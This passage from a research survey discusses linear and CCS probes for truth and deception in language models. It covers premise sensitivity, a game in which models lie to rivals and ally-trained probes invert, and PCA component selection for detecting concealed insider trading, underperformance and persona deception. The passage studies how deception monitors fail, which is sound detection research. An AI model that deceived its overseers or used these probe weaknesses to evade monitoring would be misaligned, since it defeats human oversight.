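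Irrelevant premises also had an effect. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random letters or an unrelated sentence and compared the effect with that of the original premise. For CCS trained with premises, random letters had about half the effect of the real premise on both datasets, and unrelated sentences had 55% to 71% of it. For CCS trained without premises, both replacements had roughly the same effect as the real premise, though that effect was small.

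A probe's score clearly should not change in response to random letters. Whether it should change in response to a relevant premise depends on the question the probe is meant to answer. When the premise describes a picture, the score should be the probability of the hypothesis given that description. But if the probe is meant to test whether a model encodes the fact that an earlier statement is false, the score should not change just because the statement is in the prompt.

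This ambiguity also affects the quirky models. Some of the prompts ask "Does Bob think that" a city is in the Northern hemisphere. Read literally, the correct answer is the one Bob would give, even if he is wrong about the city. Mallen and colleagues count a wrong answer from Bob as false because they are looking for facts about the city. The CCS loss does not favour either reading, because "the city is in the north" and "Bob thinks the city is in the north" can each be true or false.

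Choosing another layer does not seem to solve the problem, since Schouten and colleagues found no layer in which the probes ignored the premises and were more accurate than chance. They also compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. In the later layers of the tuned version, the probes depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, which could also help explain why probes transfer poorly to sycophantic lies in chat models.

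Finally, they shifted the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13B along a probe's direction and measured the effect on the hypothesis that followed. They tested two supervised probes and a variant of CCS. Making a supporting premise look less true lowered the probability of the hypothesis by up to about 10 percentage points. The model therefore seems to use these directions, at least in part, when it draws conclusions from the context.

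### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually followed the truth on Bob's, but their training data did not guarantee this. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that supervised probes can fail badly to follow the truth. In its game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A code that changes on every trial assigns a letter to each answer, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting a particular letter.

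The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials, so a probe trained on those trials cannot distinguish them. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. The two are opposites on rival trials, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials in the final layer.

| Model and reason for deceiving rivals | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on ally and rival trials |
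|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives rivals a constant answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives rivals a constant answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked every rival trial correctly, so the truth was still linearly readable in the first model. The 0.006 therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The probe trained on both kinds had labels for the rival trials and about twice as many examples. The paper did not compare training sets of equal size, but with more ally trials alone, the two meanings would still be impossible to tell apart.

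The inversion could arise in the same way as with negated statements. A probe trained on ally trials combines two features, the truth and the prescribed answer, and its scores reverse on rival trials if the prescribed answer is more salient. This should happen mainly near the output, where the model prepares its answer. In the models where the scores reversed, the probe trained on ally trials reached an AUROC of 1.000 in earlier layers and inverted only in later ones. Similarly, the supervised probes in the quirky models sometimes switched to Bob's answers in later layers.

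A probe can be accurate on ally trials and still fail on rival trials. In another experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals, all with the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Probes retrained on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained with a different reference instruction and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe had one of 0.986. A difference between two conditions can therefore come from retraining the probe rather than from a change in the model.

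Keeping the probe unchanged is not always better. In a harder version of the game, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In one model, a probe trained on stated bits fell to an AUROC of 0.282 on this version, while a new probe reached 1.000 by layer 24. The harder version also addresses a limitation of the main experiment, where the probe may simply read a copy of the bit from the system prompt. In an instructed Gemma model, a stated bit was readable by layer 4 but an inferred bit only after layer 16, so the model must have computed it. However, no model that had to infer the bit deceived rivals reliably, so the main result still depends on stated bits.

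The paper does not test CCS or PCA. Training without labels would not solve the problem on ally trials, because the true bit and the prescribed answer would also reverse together within each contrast pair. Unsupervised probes could train on rival trials, which would separate the two features, but nothing would indicate which one represented truth. Results from the quirky models show that adding such data can make the problem worse.

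### Choosing components that carry over

A supervised probe trained on role-played deception transferred better when Yoo and Skapars restricted it to well-chosen principal components. The average number of components was between 8 and 15, depending on the test.

The highest-variance components were sufficient only on the easiest test, in which the model denies insider trading when asked about it directly. The original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 there. Yoo and Skapars also ranked the components by their importance in two supervised probes. The components most important to the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. The components most important to a probe trained on the test data did well on reports that conceal insider trading, but worse than chance on deliberate underperformance.

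The last result can occur even though these components separate honest from deceptive responses in the test data, because the final probe's weights still came from role-play. If deceptive responses score high on a component in role-play and low in the test, the component separates the two groups in both datasets, but its weight has the wrong sign for the test. To be useful, a component has to separate the groups in the same direction in both datasets, and neither its variance nor its importance within one dataset shows whether it does.

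In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) ask Llama-3.2-3B to answer the same questions in the roles of various characters, including eight deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They average the activations for each character and apply PCA to the averages. The first component cleanly separates the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and it also has some success on five unseen deception datasets without further training.

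PCA finds deception here because the researchers chose characters who differ mainly in honesty, just as the statements in a contrast pair differ mainly in truth. Averaging over questions also removes much of the variation in subject matter.

When Mahadik and Skapars trained supervised probes on only the first three components, transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where it had been poor. Performance sometimes fell when training and test data came from the same dataset, presumably because the probes could no longer use features specific to that dataset. The same approach worked for sycophancy, and the findings held on an 8-billion-parameter model.

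These components track deceptive behaviour, which is different from falsehood. The questions for the deceptive characters focus on omissions, and a spin doctor can mislead people by leaving something out, without saying anything false. Even a perfect truth probe would miss this kind of deception. Honest mistakes are false but not deceptive, so a deception probe could miss them.
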